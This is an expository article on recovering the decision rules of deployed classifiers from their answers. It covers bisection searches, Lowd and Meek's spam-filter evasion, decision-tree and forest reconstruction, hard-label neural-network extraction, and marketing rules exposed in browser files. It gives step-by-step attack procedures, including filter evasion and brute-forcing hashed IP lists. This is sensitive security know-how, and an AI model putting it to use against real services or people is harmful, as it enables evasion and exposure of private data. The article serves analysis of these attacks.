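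The bank's model has six outputs, so each answer gives at most 2.58 bits of information. Specifying its five thresholds to the precision in the table takes about 39 bits, so a prober needs at least 16 queries, even if they already know the shape of the tree. The searches above take 40 queries because the prober usually sees only two labels along any one line and learns one bit per query.

The limit qualifies the claim that as few as 50 queries leak the input-to-output mapping. On the activity data, which have six classes, 50 labels carry at most 129 bits. The logistic regression that Atrey and colleagues trained on those data has 3,372 parameters (561 weights and one constant per class), so the prober would get less than 0.04 bits for each. He could locate the boundary along a few lines, but he couldn't determine all of it. The limit doesn't apply to a prober who sees scores, because a score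 has many digits and can carry more information than a label.

### Scores that add up many features

Each threshold in the card rule involves one feature. Many models add up weighted features instead, and then one feature's threshold depends on the values of the others. Suppose the same bank approves a loan when

income (in thousands of dollars) + 0.5 × tenure − 0.8 × utilisation > 40.

The genuine customer scores 52 + 20 − 28 = 44, so the bank approves her, but it would reject her if her income fell to 48,000. For someone with the same tenure and a utilisation of 45%, the income threshold is 56,000. Because the threshold changes with the other features, the prober learns little from a single one. He wants the ratio of the features' weights, which shows how much of one feature offsets a change in another.

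Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how to get it from labels alone. They had spammers in mind, who can send test messages to their own account and see which ones the filter blocks. For the loan rule, their method runs like this:

1. Start with one approved and one refused customer. Change the first one's features, one at a time, to the second one's values until the label flips. The feature changed last must have a weight other than zero. Say it is income.
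2. Bisect on income until the customer is only just refused. With 35% utilisation and 40 months, that happens at 48,000 dollars.
3. Lower the income by one further unit. If the unit is 10,000 dollars, the income is now 38,000.
4. Change each other feature, alone, until the label flips back. Double the size of the change until this happens, then bisect. Tenure has to rise by 20 months, to 60, or utilisation has to fall by 12.5 points, to 22.5%.

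So 20 more months of tenure, a 12.5-point drop in utilisation and 10,000 dollars more income are worth the same to the bank. Dividing gives weights of 0.5 per month of tenure and −0.8 per point of utilisation, relative to 1 per thousand dollars of income. The number of queries needed grows with the number of features and only logarithmically with the precision. The prober can't recover the scale of the weights, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number wouldn't change any decision. Labels are therefore enough to find the boundary of a logistic regression but not its probabilities.

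Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that gets past the classifier, which doesn't require mapping the whole boundary. They show that when each feature's cost is proportional to how much it changes, and these costs add up, the attacker only needs to change the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on logistic regressions that returned only labels. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations from the scores. At 0.087 milliseconds each, 2,050 queries take about a fifth of a second.

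Later algorithms can recover the boundary more accurately with fewer queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, measured the geometric error, the length of the difference between the true and recovered weights after scaling both to length one. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features, Lowd and Meek's method used 1,879 queries and had an error of 0.665, meaning the recovered boundary was tilted by about 39 degrees. An algorithm that chose each query to rule out as many candidate boundaries as possible reached an error of 0.0001 with 900 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that Lowd and Meek hadn't designed their method to minimise this error.

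These algorithms depend on being able to invent inputs. Wang and Dughmi show that with two or more features, a learner who can only pick from a pool of existing examples loses the logarithmic speed, because the pool may contain nothing close to the parts of the boundary the learner needs to test. A prober looking for the point where an offer changes therefore does better with invented customers than with realistic ones.

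An app can also do the search for the prober. Some lenders tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have got her approved, and her application with that change made is a point on the boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that one such answer reveals the entire boundary of a linear classifier if the distance measure used to find the smallest change is smooth, and that otherwise one more answer than there are features is enough. For comparison, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) copied logistic regressions from the labels of random queries. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so reducing it tenfold took about 100 times as many.

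Tramèr and colleagues note that Lowd and Meek's method doesn't carry over to models with more than two classes. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes the boundary of a typical neural network as made of flat pieces, with bends where they meet. Weight ratios found at one point therefore hold only nearby.

### Yes-or-no features and unknown features

Bisection doesn't work on yes-or-no features, such as whether a customer has a mortgage, because there are no intermediate values to test. Lowd and Meek prove that with such features, deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A feature with a tiny weight matters only when the other features bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is as hard as picking numbers from a list so that they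 add up to a given total.

A spammer can still get past the classifier. In Lowd and Meek's method, he starts with a legitimate message that the filter lets through and treats it as his spam message with many words changed. He undoes every change he can without getting blocked, then replaces pairs of changes with a single change wherever the message still gets through, and repeats both steps until neither works. Lowd and Meek prove that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

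One experiment tested this method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer didn't know the features and guessed that English words would be among them. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run changed 23 words to beat one filter and 10 to beat the other, using 261,000 and 119,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, it changed 34 and 12, using 25,000 and 10,000 queries. That shorter list, equal to about a third of one percent of the features, worked nearly as well as the full dictionary. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer could not begin because it never found a word that flipped the label.

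A black-box prober is in a similar position, since he sees everything the app collects but not what the model uses. Bisection helps here too. Suppose the app collects 1,000 items and two complete records get different offers. He copies the first 500 items of one record into the other and checks whether the offer changes, then copies more or fewer items, halving the adjustment each time. After ten queries he has two records that differ in a single item and get different offers, so that item matters. Lowd and Meek's version, which changes one item at a time, could take 1,000 queries. Each bisection search finds only one item, but padding the app with surplus data barely slows it, because doubling the number of items adds one query.

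Sometimes the app transforms its inputs before passing them to the model, such as by turning an occupation into a set of yes-or-no columns. The prober can't run line searches over those columns. Tramèr and colleagues worked around this by training a copy, querying the original model on the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, and retraining the copy on the results. For linear models, the encoding had no major effect on this method's accuracy.

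### Randomised answers

A company could make its model give a wrong answer now and then, so that the prober discards the half of the interval that contains the threshold. If the app flips a yes-or-no label with probability p, each answer carries only

1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information when the app flips 10% of its answers and 0.03 bits when it flips 40%. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, derive how many queries a search needs at a given flip rate. Their formula is exact only in the limit of large searches. For 1,000 positions and a 1% chance of ending in the wrong place, it gives about 24 queries at a 10% flip rate and about 450 at 40%, compared with 10 when every answer is right.

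The simplest way to search despite noise is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this works if the right label is more likely than the wrong one for every input and the app draws its errors afresh each time. They also tested an algorithm that needs fewer queries than simple repetition, using the 64-feature digits. With 40% of the labels flipped, it needed 36,546 queries, compared with 900 for the algorithm they used without noise. Those 36,546 queries would take about three seconds on a phone, while that much noise would give two in five customers the wrong answer. Noise concentrated near the boundary is harder to average away, because the wrong label can be as likely as the right one in that region.

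### Noise that leaves the label unchanged

Atrey and colleagues tested goal A-2 only in their 2023 paper. The goal is to find varied inputs that keep the genuine input's class. They took 100 genuine inputs with features scaled from −1 to 1, added a random number between −0.01 and 0.01 to every feature, and counted how often the label stayed the same, without searching for a boundary.

| Altered inputs that kept their label | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
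|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 96.18% | 99.85% | 99.72% |
| Digits | 98.67% | 99.73% | 100% |

On the activity data, widening the noise reduced the share of labels that stayed the same. The drop was largest for the forest, which kept its label in only about 50% of cases. Altering fewer features left more labels unchanged.

The paper is wrong to present the high percentages as success at "exploiting decision boundaries", as the bank's card rule shows. On the rule's scales, noise of 0.01 amounts to 500 dollars of income, half a percentage point of utilisation and 0.6 months of tenure. The cash-back customer's nearest boundary is 15 points of utilisation away, 30 times the largest change the noise can make. Every altered copy of her record gets the cash-back card, so the attack scores 100% without coming near a threshold.

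The same attack scores about 99.25% when averaged over customers spread evenly across the whole range, in the middle of the published results. The score would still be about 99.25% if the bank moved its threshold from 30,000 to 40,000 dollars, so it can't help anyone find the threshold. It measures only local stability, meaning that few inputs lie very close to a boundary.

The test is weaker still with hundreds of features. Noise of this size moves an activity recording a total distance of about 0.14, but the changes in its 561 features mostly cancel out, so the recording typically moves only about 0.006 towards or away from a flat boundary. A change of the same total size aimed straight at the boundary would move the recording 24 times as far towards it.

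Atrey and colleagues also found differences between classes. They measured how much variation each class tolerated by the distance between altered inputs that kept their label. Sitting, standing and lying down tolerated more than walking and climbing stairs, if the class numbers follow the order in which they list the activities. But two noisy copies of the same recording lie about 0.19 apart whatever the activity, so the differences probably reflect how much the genuine recordings in each class vary.

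The result does support the more modest claim that many altered inputs get the same treatment. Someone who finds one profile that earns the fee waiver can generate thousands of slightly different ones that also earn it. An accepted picture can be posted in many versions, since noise of 0.01 changes each pixel by about one grey level out of 256. But a rejected picture stays rejected under the same noise. The cheat in Atrey and colleagues' image example wants a forbidden picture to pass, so the unchanged results counted as successes don't help him.

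The answers that the experiment counted as failures would have been more useful to the prober, because each pairs the genuine input with a nearby one that has a different label, and bisection needs such a pair. By that standard, the prober would have learned the most from the forest, which Atrey and colleagues call the more robust model. Matching labels also reveal less than differing ones. If a linear classifier gives several inputs the same label, the prober can infer labels only for the points between them, which for this noise lie in a box 0.02 wide. Once the prober has examples of both labels, the regions where labels can be inferred extend beyond the queried points, as *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* shows.

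An experiment could test how well a prober locates boundaries by giving him a fixed number of queries and asking where the label changes. The researchers have the model, so they can compute the true change point and report his error after 10, 50 and 1,000 queries, in dollars or months where the features have such units. They could also report the geometric error for linear models and count the boundaries he missed for any model. On the activity data, eight queries would locate the change between two recordings to within 1/200 of the distance between them. Determining a single flat boundary across 561 features takes at least 561 such points, or about 4,500 queries at eight per point, which is 90 times the 50 that Atrey and colleagues mention.

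## Rebuilding a complete rule from its boundaries

Bisection locates a threshold along one line. To rebuild the whole rule, the prober must find every threshold and work out which customers each one applies to. The bank's 114-month threshold, for example, matters only at incomes of 80,000 dollars or more. The difficulty depends mainly on the type of model. A few hundred queries can rebuild a small decision tree exactly, while the best published attack on a small neural network that returns only labels takes billions.

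### Following a decision tree from leaf to leaf

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs, such as all customers with incomes from 30,000 to just under 80,000 dollars and utilisation under 50%. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues devised a path-finding attack that maps these boxes one at a time. It requires a leaf identifier, which is anything in the model's answer that shows which leaf the input reached. The cloud services of the time unintentionally supplied one by returning a confidence score with each label. The score depended on the training examples in the leaf, so a label and score together often identified a single leaf.

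The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick any input and record its leaf identifier.
2. Vary one numeric feature over its full range, holding the others fixed, and bisect wherever the identifier changes. For a feature with categories, try each category.
3. Do the same for every other feature. The ranges that leave the identifier unchanged form the sides of the leaf's box.
4. Each new identifier comes with an input that reaches it. Move to one of these inputs and repeat until every leaf has a box.

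In the bank's rule each offer belongs to one leaf, so the label alone can identify the leaf. Starting from the genuine customer, the prober finds the box of inputs that get the cash-back card, and in doing so finds customers who get the basic card, the travel card and the balance transfer. He then varies the travel-card customer's tenure, which leads to the fee waiver, and raises the basic-card customer's utilisation, which leads to "no offer". At a precision of 100 dollars, one percentage point and one month, each leaf takes about 33 queries and the whole rule about 200. The five separate searches take only 45 queries in total, but path-finding doesn't need a customer with a fee waiver to start from.

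Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on eight trees that users of BigML, a machine learning service, had published. Five of them show the range of results:

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries | Agreement on real data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 100% |
| Medical cover | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
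| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 100% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 100% |

The attack copied a tree perfectly whenever every leaf had its own identifier. The copy of the spam tree agreed with the original on every random input but was wrong about one real message in eight, so random inputs can be a misleading test.

A faster version relied on BigML accepting queries with some features left blank. The service answered these from the point in the tree where it ran out of information, so a completely blank query returned the identifier of the tree's first question. The researchers then filled in one feature at a time, and the answer changed only for the feature that this question used. Repeating this down the tree took 1,150 queries for the credit tree and 29,609 for the tax tree, and it copied the steak tree perfectly with 4,013. In a live test, they put the credit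 tree up for sale from one account and copied it from another in about ten minutes, most of it spent waiting half a second for each answer. On a phone, at 0.087 milliseconds per query, even 101,057 queries would take about nine seconds.

An app that shows only its chosen offer reveals less than BigML did in 2016, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test tree extraction from labels alone. Extraction from labels is harder because several leaves can share a label. Suppose the bank raised its utilisation limit for middle incomes from 50% to 70% for customers of at least 100 months' standing. If the prober varied the genuine customer's tenure at 35% utilisation, he would see cash-back throughout. If he varied a balance-transfer customer's tenure at 100% utilisation, he would again see no change. He would conclude that tenure doesn't matter at these incomes and miss the exception. If each leaf had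 its own identifier, he would notice a change at 100 months.

### Rebuilding trees from the nearest counterfactual

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests would be harder to copy than single trees, but they didn't test any forests. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) copied forests exactly with fewer than 150 queries. However, each query returned a counterfactual explanation, which reveals much more than a label. It gives the nearest input that would change the decision, like the advice some lenders give rejected applicants.

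The Tree Reconstruction Attack keeps a list of boxes to examine, starting with one that covers the full range of inputs. It takes a box from the list, looks up the label at the centre, and asks for the nearest input inside the same box with a different label. If there is one, the attack cuts the box in two at the value where the label changed and adds both parts to the list. If there is none, every input in the box has the same label, and the box becomes a leaf.

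Applied to the card rule, with each feature measured as a share of its range, the attack goes through the customers with utilisation under 50% like this:

| Box | Offer at the centre | Nearest change of offer |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | Balance transfer | Utilisation under 50% |
| Utilisation under 50% | Cash-back card | Income under $30,000 |
| … and income under $30,000 | Basic card | None |
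| … and income $30,000 or more | Cash-back card | Income $80,000 |
| … and income $30,000 to under $80,000 | Cash-back card | None |
| … and income $80,000 or more | Travel card | Tenure 114 months |
| … and tenure under 114 months | Travel card | None |
| … and tenure 114 months or more | Fee waiver | None |

Covering the customers with higher utilisation takes seven more boxes, so rebuilding the whole rule takes 15 queries. A prober who sees only labels would need at least 16. Counterfactuals reduce the number because each one gives the exact position of a threshold.

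The rebuilt tree has eight leaves, while the bank's has six. It splits on utilisation first, although utilisation is irrelevant for high earners, so the travel card and the fee waiver each appear twice. But both trees give every customer the same offer, so they are functionally equivalent. A copy f̂ is functionally equivalent to the original f if f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. This is a stronger condition than high fidelity, which concerns only the inputs in a test set. The copy of the spam tree had a perfect score on random inputs but was not functionally equivalent to the original.

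Khouna and colleagues also worked out how far the attack can fall short of the best possible one. They borrowed a measure from the study of robots that have to map an unknown building. An attack is c-competitive if it never needs more than c times as many queries as someone who already knows the model and only has to confirm it. For a tree with n different thresholds, that person needs at least 2n + 1 queries, one for each threshold and one for each of n + 1 leaves. If feature i has s_i of the thresholds and there are m features, the attack's ratio is

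[Σ_i s_i · Π_{j<i}(s_j + 1) + Π_j (s_j + 1)] / (2n + 1) ≤ [2(1 + n/m)^m − 1] / (2n + 1).

The card rule has two thresholds on income, one on utilisation and one on tenure. In the worst case, rebuilding a rule of this shape takes 23 queries, about 2.6 times the minimum of 9. The ratio grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three thresholds each could take about 2.1 million queries, against a minimum of 61. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the input range in this way can guarantee a better ratio. The worst cases look like chessboards, where every threshold matters in combination with all the others, and a company is unlikely to want a pricing rule like that.

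In their experiments, the attack copied single trees with far fewer queries than path-finding, usually by factors of ten to a thousand or more. The advantage shrank for large trees trained on the datasets with the most features. For random forests, they used COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Average queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
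| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The number of queries grew only as about the 0.38th power of the number of nodes, because many trees in a forest make the same cuts, so a forest of 100 trees can be equivalent to one fairly compact tree. The result is weaker evidence about larger problems, since this version of COMPAS has only five features. Three are yes-or-no and the other two take discrete values, so a prober could probably have queried the model on every possible combination.

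The attack also assumes a source of answers that always returns the nearest counterfactual, restricts its search to any box the attacker chooses, and reliably reports when the box contains none. A lender that tells a rejected applicant what to change gives only one suggestion, with none of these guarantees. The report that a box contains no counterfactual is especially valuable because no number of labels can rule out a very narrow band with a different offer.

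Khouna and colleagues supplied these answers with OCEAN, a program that finds the nearest counterfactual by solving an optimisation problem built from the trees, so running it on a bank's forest requires the model file. The attack could still be useful to someone who has the file, because it would turn a hundred voting trees into a single readable one.

A prober without the file would have to rely on whatever explanations the app offers, but could train a copy of the model on them, as two earlier attacks did. With 3,000 queries, these attacks produced copies that reached 98% to 100% agreement with the COMPAS forests. In most comparisons, the attacks did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and didn't all lie beside a boundary.

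### What a neural network reveals through its labels

Each threshold in a tree tests a single feature, so one search finds a cut that holds across a whole box. A neural network's boundary doesn't line up with the features in this way. In the networks that these attacks target, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't. As long as no neuron switches between on (positive) and off (zero), every class score changes linearly with the input.

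A prober who sees the model's scores can vary the input and find where their slope changes. A neuron switches on or off at that point, so its total is exactly zero, which gives the prober an equation for its weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) explains why this method fails when the model returns only a label. The label stays the same at most of these points, so the prober can't detect them. He can detect only the points where the label changes, which show where two classes have equal scores but reveal nothing directly about the neurons.

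The shape of the boundary gives the neurons away. Its flat pieces typically meet where a neuron switches, so a prober can use these bends in place of the changes in slope:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
2. Walk along the boundary until it bends, and measure its direction on both sides of the bend.
3. Collect many bends and group those that come from the same neuron. The group determines the neuron's weights, apart from their scale and sign.
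4. Work out the sign, which tells on which side of the bend the neuron is on.
5. Use the recovered layer to look "through" it at the next one, and repeat.

Measuring a direction takes many queries because it requires a very precise bisection for every input feature. In the most recent experiments, each bend took roughly 265,000 queries.

### The dispute over polynomial time

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the running time doubles with each added neuron, it is exponential, and a large network is impractical to attack. An attack presented at Asiacrypt 2024 guessed the signs of all the neurons in a layer together, which takes exponential time. The largest networks it targeted had four hidden neurons.

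Carlini and colleagues replaced the guessing and claimed that their attack was polynomial in both queries and time. They demonstrated it on a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They estimated that the Asiacrypt attack would need 2^256 steps for the same network. They said their attack could fail in extreme cases, such as when a neuron plays no part in shaping the boundary, but considered these unlikely in normally trained networks.

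The demonstration was weaker than the claim. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that it was a proof of concept that used inside knowledge of the network, which a real prober would not have. It also left out the time needed to compare a million bends in pairs, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would take weeks of computation.

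Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo challenged the theory in October 2025, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. The attack needs to find bends for every neuron, but a neuron that is always on never causes one. They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on images of digits and clothing. The neuron that switched least often in each layer became exponentially less likely to switch with depth. In a sample of a million bends, each neuron's share was proportional to how often it switched. Finding the rarest bends in a deep network would therefore take exponentially many queries.

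Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, since it contributes nothing to the output. But missing a neuron that is always on distorts the weights recovered for the next layer. Collecting more bends reduced this error only up to a point, so the researchers worked out the missing neuron's contribution from the bends that the next layer causes. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original as long as the missing neuron stays on.

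The objection is sound, but it concerns deep networks. When the same three researchers later attacked trained networks with four and six hidden layers, they found no neuron that was always on. A network that picks card offers from a few dozen customer features would probably be shallow too, and the obstacle with shallow networks is the number of queries needed.

Two papers in 2026 made the attack more practical. In August, Chen and colleagues grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the method of Carlini and colleagues. Using labels alone, they then recovered weights, without their signs, from a digit-reading network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first layer took about three minutes, and the second took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. In the third, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons in 6.6 hours with 4.9 billion queries.

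In September, Ito, Miura and Todo used only labels to complete the whole attack on trained networks (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). Carlini and colleagues had recently demonstrated an end-to-end attack too, but on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights made the signs much easier to find. The older method found a sign by walking along the boundary in both directions from hundreds of bends and checking which direction reached another bend in a later layer sooner. Ito and colleagues instead compare a neuron's weights with the boundary's direction on each side of a bend. On the side where the neuron is on, the neuron helps set that direction, so the match between weights and direction varies more from bend to bend. This comparison takes no further queries. In a test that gave both methods the same 50 bends per neuron,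 the new method got 506 of 510 signs right and the old one got 337.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Queries | Agreement, digits | Agreement, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 16 | 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% | 100.00% |
| Six hidden layers of 16 | 96 | 106 billion | 99.95% | 99.74% |

Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were on for 1% of inputs or fewer. They measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of random noise, so these figures don't show how often the copies agree on real pictures. The spam tree shows why that difference can matter. The attack also assumes that the prober knows the network's layout, can send it any numbers, and gets high-precision answers. Developers often round a phone model's numbers to make it smaller and faster, which would probably make small bends harder to measure.

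### The price of a copy and the price of a rule

The methods above allow a fairer test of the contrast that Atrey and colleagues drew between thousands of queries for a copy and about 50 for the rule:

| Target | What the prober sees | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card rule's five thresholds, given where to look | Labels | 45 | Within $100, one point or one month |
| The whole card rule, by path-finding | Labels | About 200 | Same precision |
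| Logistic regressions | Scores | 41 on average | Exact copy |
| Logistic regressions | Labels | 827 on average | Over 99% agreement |
| Credit tree with 26 leaves | Labels and confidence scores | 1,722 | Exact copy |
| Small neural networks | Labels | 108,200 on average | 98% to 99% agreement |
| Neural network with 64 hidden neurons | Labels | 5.3 billion | Nearly every neuron |

The figures for logistic regressions and small neural networks come from Tramèr and colleagues, who made the approximate copies by training new models on the original models' answers.

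Fifty queries are enough to find the card rule's thresholds, but only if the prober already has a customer on each side of every threshold. Recovering the whole rule takes about 200 queries. Once he has found every threshold and the customers it applies to, he has the complete tree, which is also a copy of the model.

The contrast holds for neural networks, but both original figures are too low. If the bank replaced its tree with a small network, the income at which the offer changes would vary with utilisation and tenure, so each threshold would apply to only one kind of customer. At about ten queries per threshold, 50 queries would find both income thresholds for two or three kinds of customer. A competitor who wanted both thresholds for 100 kinds of customer would need about 2,000 queries, which is still around 50 times fewer than an approximate copy takes and more than two million times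 fewer than the attack by Ito and colleagues takes.

On a phone, at the speed that Atrey and colleagues measured, the 2,000 queries would take under a fifth of a second and the 108,200 about nine seconds, so a prober has little reason to reduce either number. The 5.3 billion would take more than five days, and the 106 billion more than three months. Free queries can therefore still take too long, although a prober who can move the model to a faster computer would wait much less.

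It is also unclear why a competitor would want the exact copy. An attacker can use a copy of a cloud model to avoid paying for predictions, but someone with the bank's app can already run its model for free. A copy would help him if he wanted to build the network into his own product, but it wouldn't tell him the pricing rule. Even after the months of queries needed to make the copy, he would have to query it to find out who gets the cash-back card.

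## Offer, experiment and bidding rules sent to browsers

Many commercial rules can be read without probing, because websites send them to the visitor's browser, where a program in the page applies them. They are usually lists of conditions written by a marketer rather than trained models. Anyone who opens such a list can see the whole rule, including parts that probing would be very unlikely to reveal.

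### Optimizely's readable experiments

Optimizely runs A/B tests on other companies' websites, changing a headline, button or offer for some visitors. A site that uses the service includes Optimizely's script in its pages. In 2016 that script contained data defining the site's experiments and the groups of visitors, called audiences, that each experiment targeted. Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes what a Princeton project found when it collected these scripts from the home pages of the 100,000 most popular sites in January of that year.

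The project found 3,306 sites that used Optimizely, with about 51,471 experiments between them and an average of 2.4 variations per experiment. The total overstates the number of commercial tests, because some developers used the service to release bug fixes and others left behind entries with names like "delete me".

The script also contained the names that the site's own staff had given to audiences. Connectify, which sells networking software, had grouped visitors from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark and New Zealand under the label "Countries that are Likely to Pay". A prober who kept changing his apparent location might have noticed that a site treated these eight countries alike, but he would have had to guess why.

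A fitness-tracker company had a list of six internet addresses labelled "IP addresses Spending more than $1000". In a past experiment, visitors from these addresses saw a button suggesting they either "learn more" about a product or "buy now". There are about 4.3 billion addresses of the common older type, so a prober who could feed in any address would need about 700 million random queries, on average, to hit one of the six. The list also exposed the company's customers. Reisman traced two of the addresses to a medical research institute and a magazine, and three to customers of the internet provider Comcast whom he could not identify.

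Reisman regarded this openness as an accident of one company's engineering, though he thought websites should be transparent by default.

### Hashed rules and readable thresholds

The exposure persists at other services, at least in part. Eppo, which also runs experiments for other companies, sends its clients' rules to browsers and phones in a configuration file. In its documentation page *Configuration obfuscation*, online in June 2026, Eppo warns that users may be able to access this file and says it therefore hashes parts of the contents.

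A hash function turns text into a code that nobody can directly reverse. The same text always gives the same code, so Eppo's program can hash the visitor's country and check whether the result is on the list. Hashing doesn't preserve order, so the program needs the actual threshold to test whether an income is under 30,000 dollars. Eppo therefore encodes numeric thresholds instead of hashing them. Anyone can reverse the encoding, and Eppo advises its clients not to put sensitive values in these thresholds.

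If the invented bank used this service to hand out its card offers, the file would contain its rule in these forms:

| Part of the bank's rule | Form in the file | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the experiment | Hashed | Guess names and compare the hashes |
| Feature, such as income | Hashed | Guess names and compare the hashes |
| Comparison, such as "less than" | Hashed | Try the few possible comparisons |
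| Threshold, such as 30,000 | Encoded | Decode it |
| Names of the offers | Plain | Read them |
| Share of customers in each test | Plain | Read it |

An outsider can recover the hashed entries by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches. This is easy for countries, since there are only about 200. The fitness company's six addresses would not be safe either, because an ordinary computer can run a fast hash function on all 4.3 billion possible addresses in under an hour. Hashing protects only values that an outsider couldn't list in advance, such as long random customer numbers. On Android, Eppo hashes the names of the experiments but not the targeting rules.

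### How Adobe Target decides in the browser

Adobe Target, a product for testing and personalising websites, can make its decisions on Adobe's servers or in the visitor's browser. Adobe calls the second option on-device decisioning. As Adobe's *On-device decisioning for at.js* sets out, it works like this:

1. A marketer defines an activity, such as an A/B test or an offer for a particular audience.
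2. Adobe's servers collect all the activities that qualify into one rule file and copy it to a delivery network with servers near the visitors. This takes five to ten minutes.
3. On the first visit, a script in the page called at.js downloads the file, and the browser keeps a copy.
4. The script works through the rules in the browser's memory, picks the content for this visitor and rewrites the page.
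5. The page reports what happened to Adobe's data-collection servers.

On later visits the script uses the stored copy. The website's owner sets how many minutes may pass before the browser checks for a newer one.

If the bank set up its six offers this way, every visitor's browser would receive a file containing all six and their conditions. The file would include the exact income thresholds, whereas rebuilding the rule by path-finding takes about 200 queries and locates them only to within 100 dollars. It would also include any narrow exception that a search could miss, and the bank's other on-device activities, which the prober might not have thought to look for.

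By default, Adobe makes every decision on its own servers, and it sends the rules to browsers only if the site owner switches on the on-device option. For sites that need both kinds of decision, Adobe recommends a hybrid mode. A new visitor gets the first decision from the server while the rule file downloads in the background, so that a large file doesn't slow the page. After that, the script decides in memory wherever it can and calls the server for the rest. Every visitor can still get the file in hybrid mode. The file also marks which places on the page have a server-side activity, so an outsider can see where the hidden rules apply.

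Adobe keeps its machine learning on the server. Product recommendations need a server call, as do Automated Personalization and Auto-Target, the two features that choose content with a trained model. Adobe (2026) writes in its security overview that it periodically sends the trained models to its "edge" servers, which use them to choose content in real time. Server-side decisions can also use a stored profile of the visitor's past behaviour.

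Atrey and colleagues imagined a bank website that ran its trained model on the device. Adobe Target sends the device only the marketer's rules and keeps the model on the server. An outsider can still probe that model by loading pages with different profiles, but each query goes through Adobe's servers, so Adobe can count them.

### What Adobe does to protect the file

Adobe promises on its product page *Enterprise governance* to keep experiments, audiences and strategy secure with files "obfuscated at the source". Obfuscation makes a file harder for a person to read, but the at.js script must still be able to interpret the rules, and it runs in the visitor's browser, where visitors can study how it does so. They can also probe the rules without studying the script, by changing their own details and watching which content it picks, with no limit on queries.

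Adobe's security overview also states that connections between all components are encrypted. Encryption stops others on the network from reading the file in transit, but the visitor who receives it can still read it. Adobe's *Rule artifact overview* identifies the format as JSON, a common text format, and includes a sample.

### What the files leave out

These files don't need to contain the test results. A rival who reads the bank's file learns that the balance-transfer offer starts at 50% utilisation, but not how many customers accept it, how much the bank earns from each, or whether the bank based the 50% threshold on careful analysis. The bank's profit margins and customer records stay on its own systems.

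Someone who saves the file every week can infer some of the experiment results. Suppose the bank shows half of its travel-card customers a card with no annual fee and the other half a card with bonus miles. If the next month's file shows everyone the bonus-miles card, that offer probably did better. A change in a threshold is harder to interpret, since the bank might have made it because of losses, a new law or a marketing campaign.

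### Bidding code in the browser

An advertiser usually calculates its bid for an ad space on its own servers and sends only the amount. Google's Protected Audience system, built into Chrome, moved the calculation to the user's device. Google wanted to let companies advertise to past visitors to their websites without using third-party cookies, the files that let other companies follow a user from site to site. According to Google's *Bid in an auction to buy an ad slot*, the advertiser supplies the code that generates the bid, and the browser runs it.

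Suppose the bank wants to advertise its travel card to people who have looked at the card's web page. Thomson (2024), in *Protected Audience Privacy Analysis*, a study for the browser maker Mozilla, gives a general account of the process, which in this case would go as follows:

1. When someone opens the travel-card page, the bank asks the browser to store an "interest group", a label with some data about the visit. It includes the address of the bidding code.
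2. The same person later opens a news site, and the company that sells the site's ad space starts an auction in the browser.
3. The browser fetches the bank's code and runs it once for each interest group the bank has stored. The code can use the stored data, details of the page, live data from a server, and the browser's own records, such as which of the bank's ads have already won.
4. The browser runs the seller's code, which screens each bid and can adjust it.
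5. The browser shows the ad with the highest adjusted bid, without letting the news site know which ad it is.

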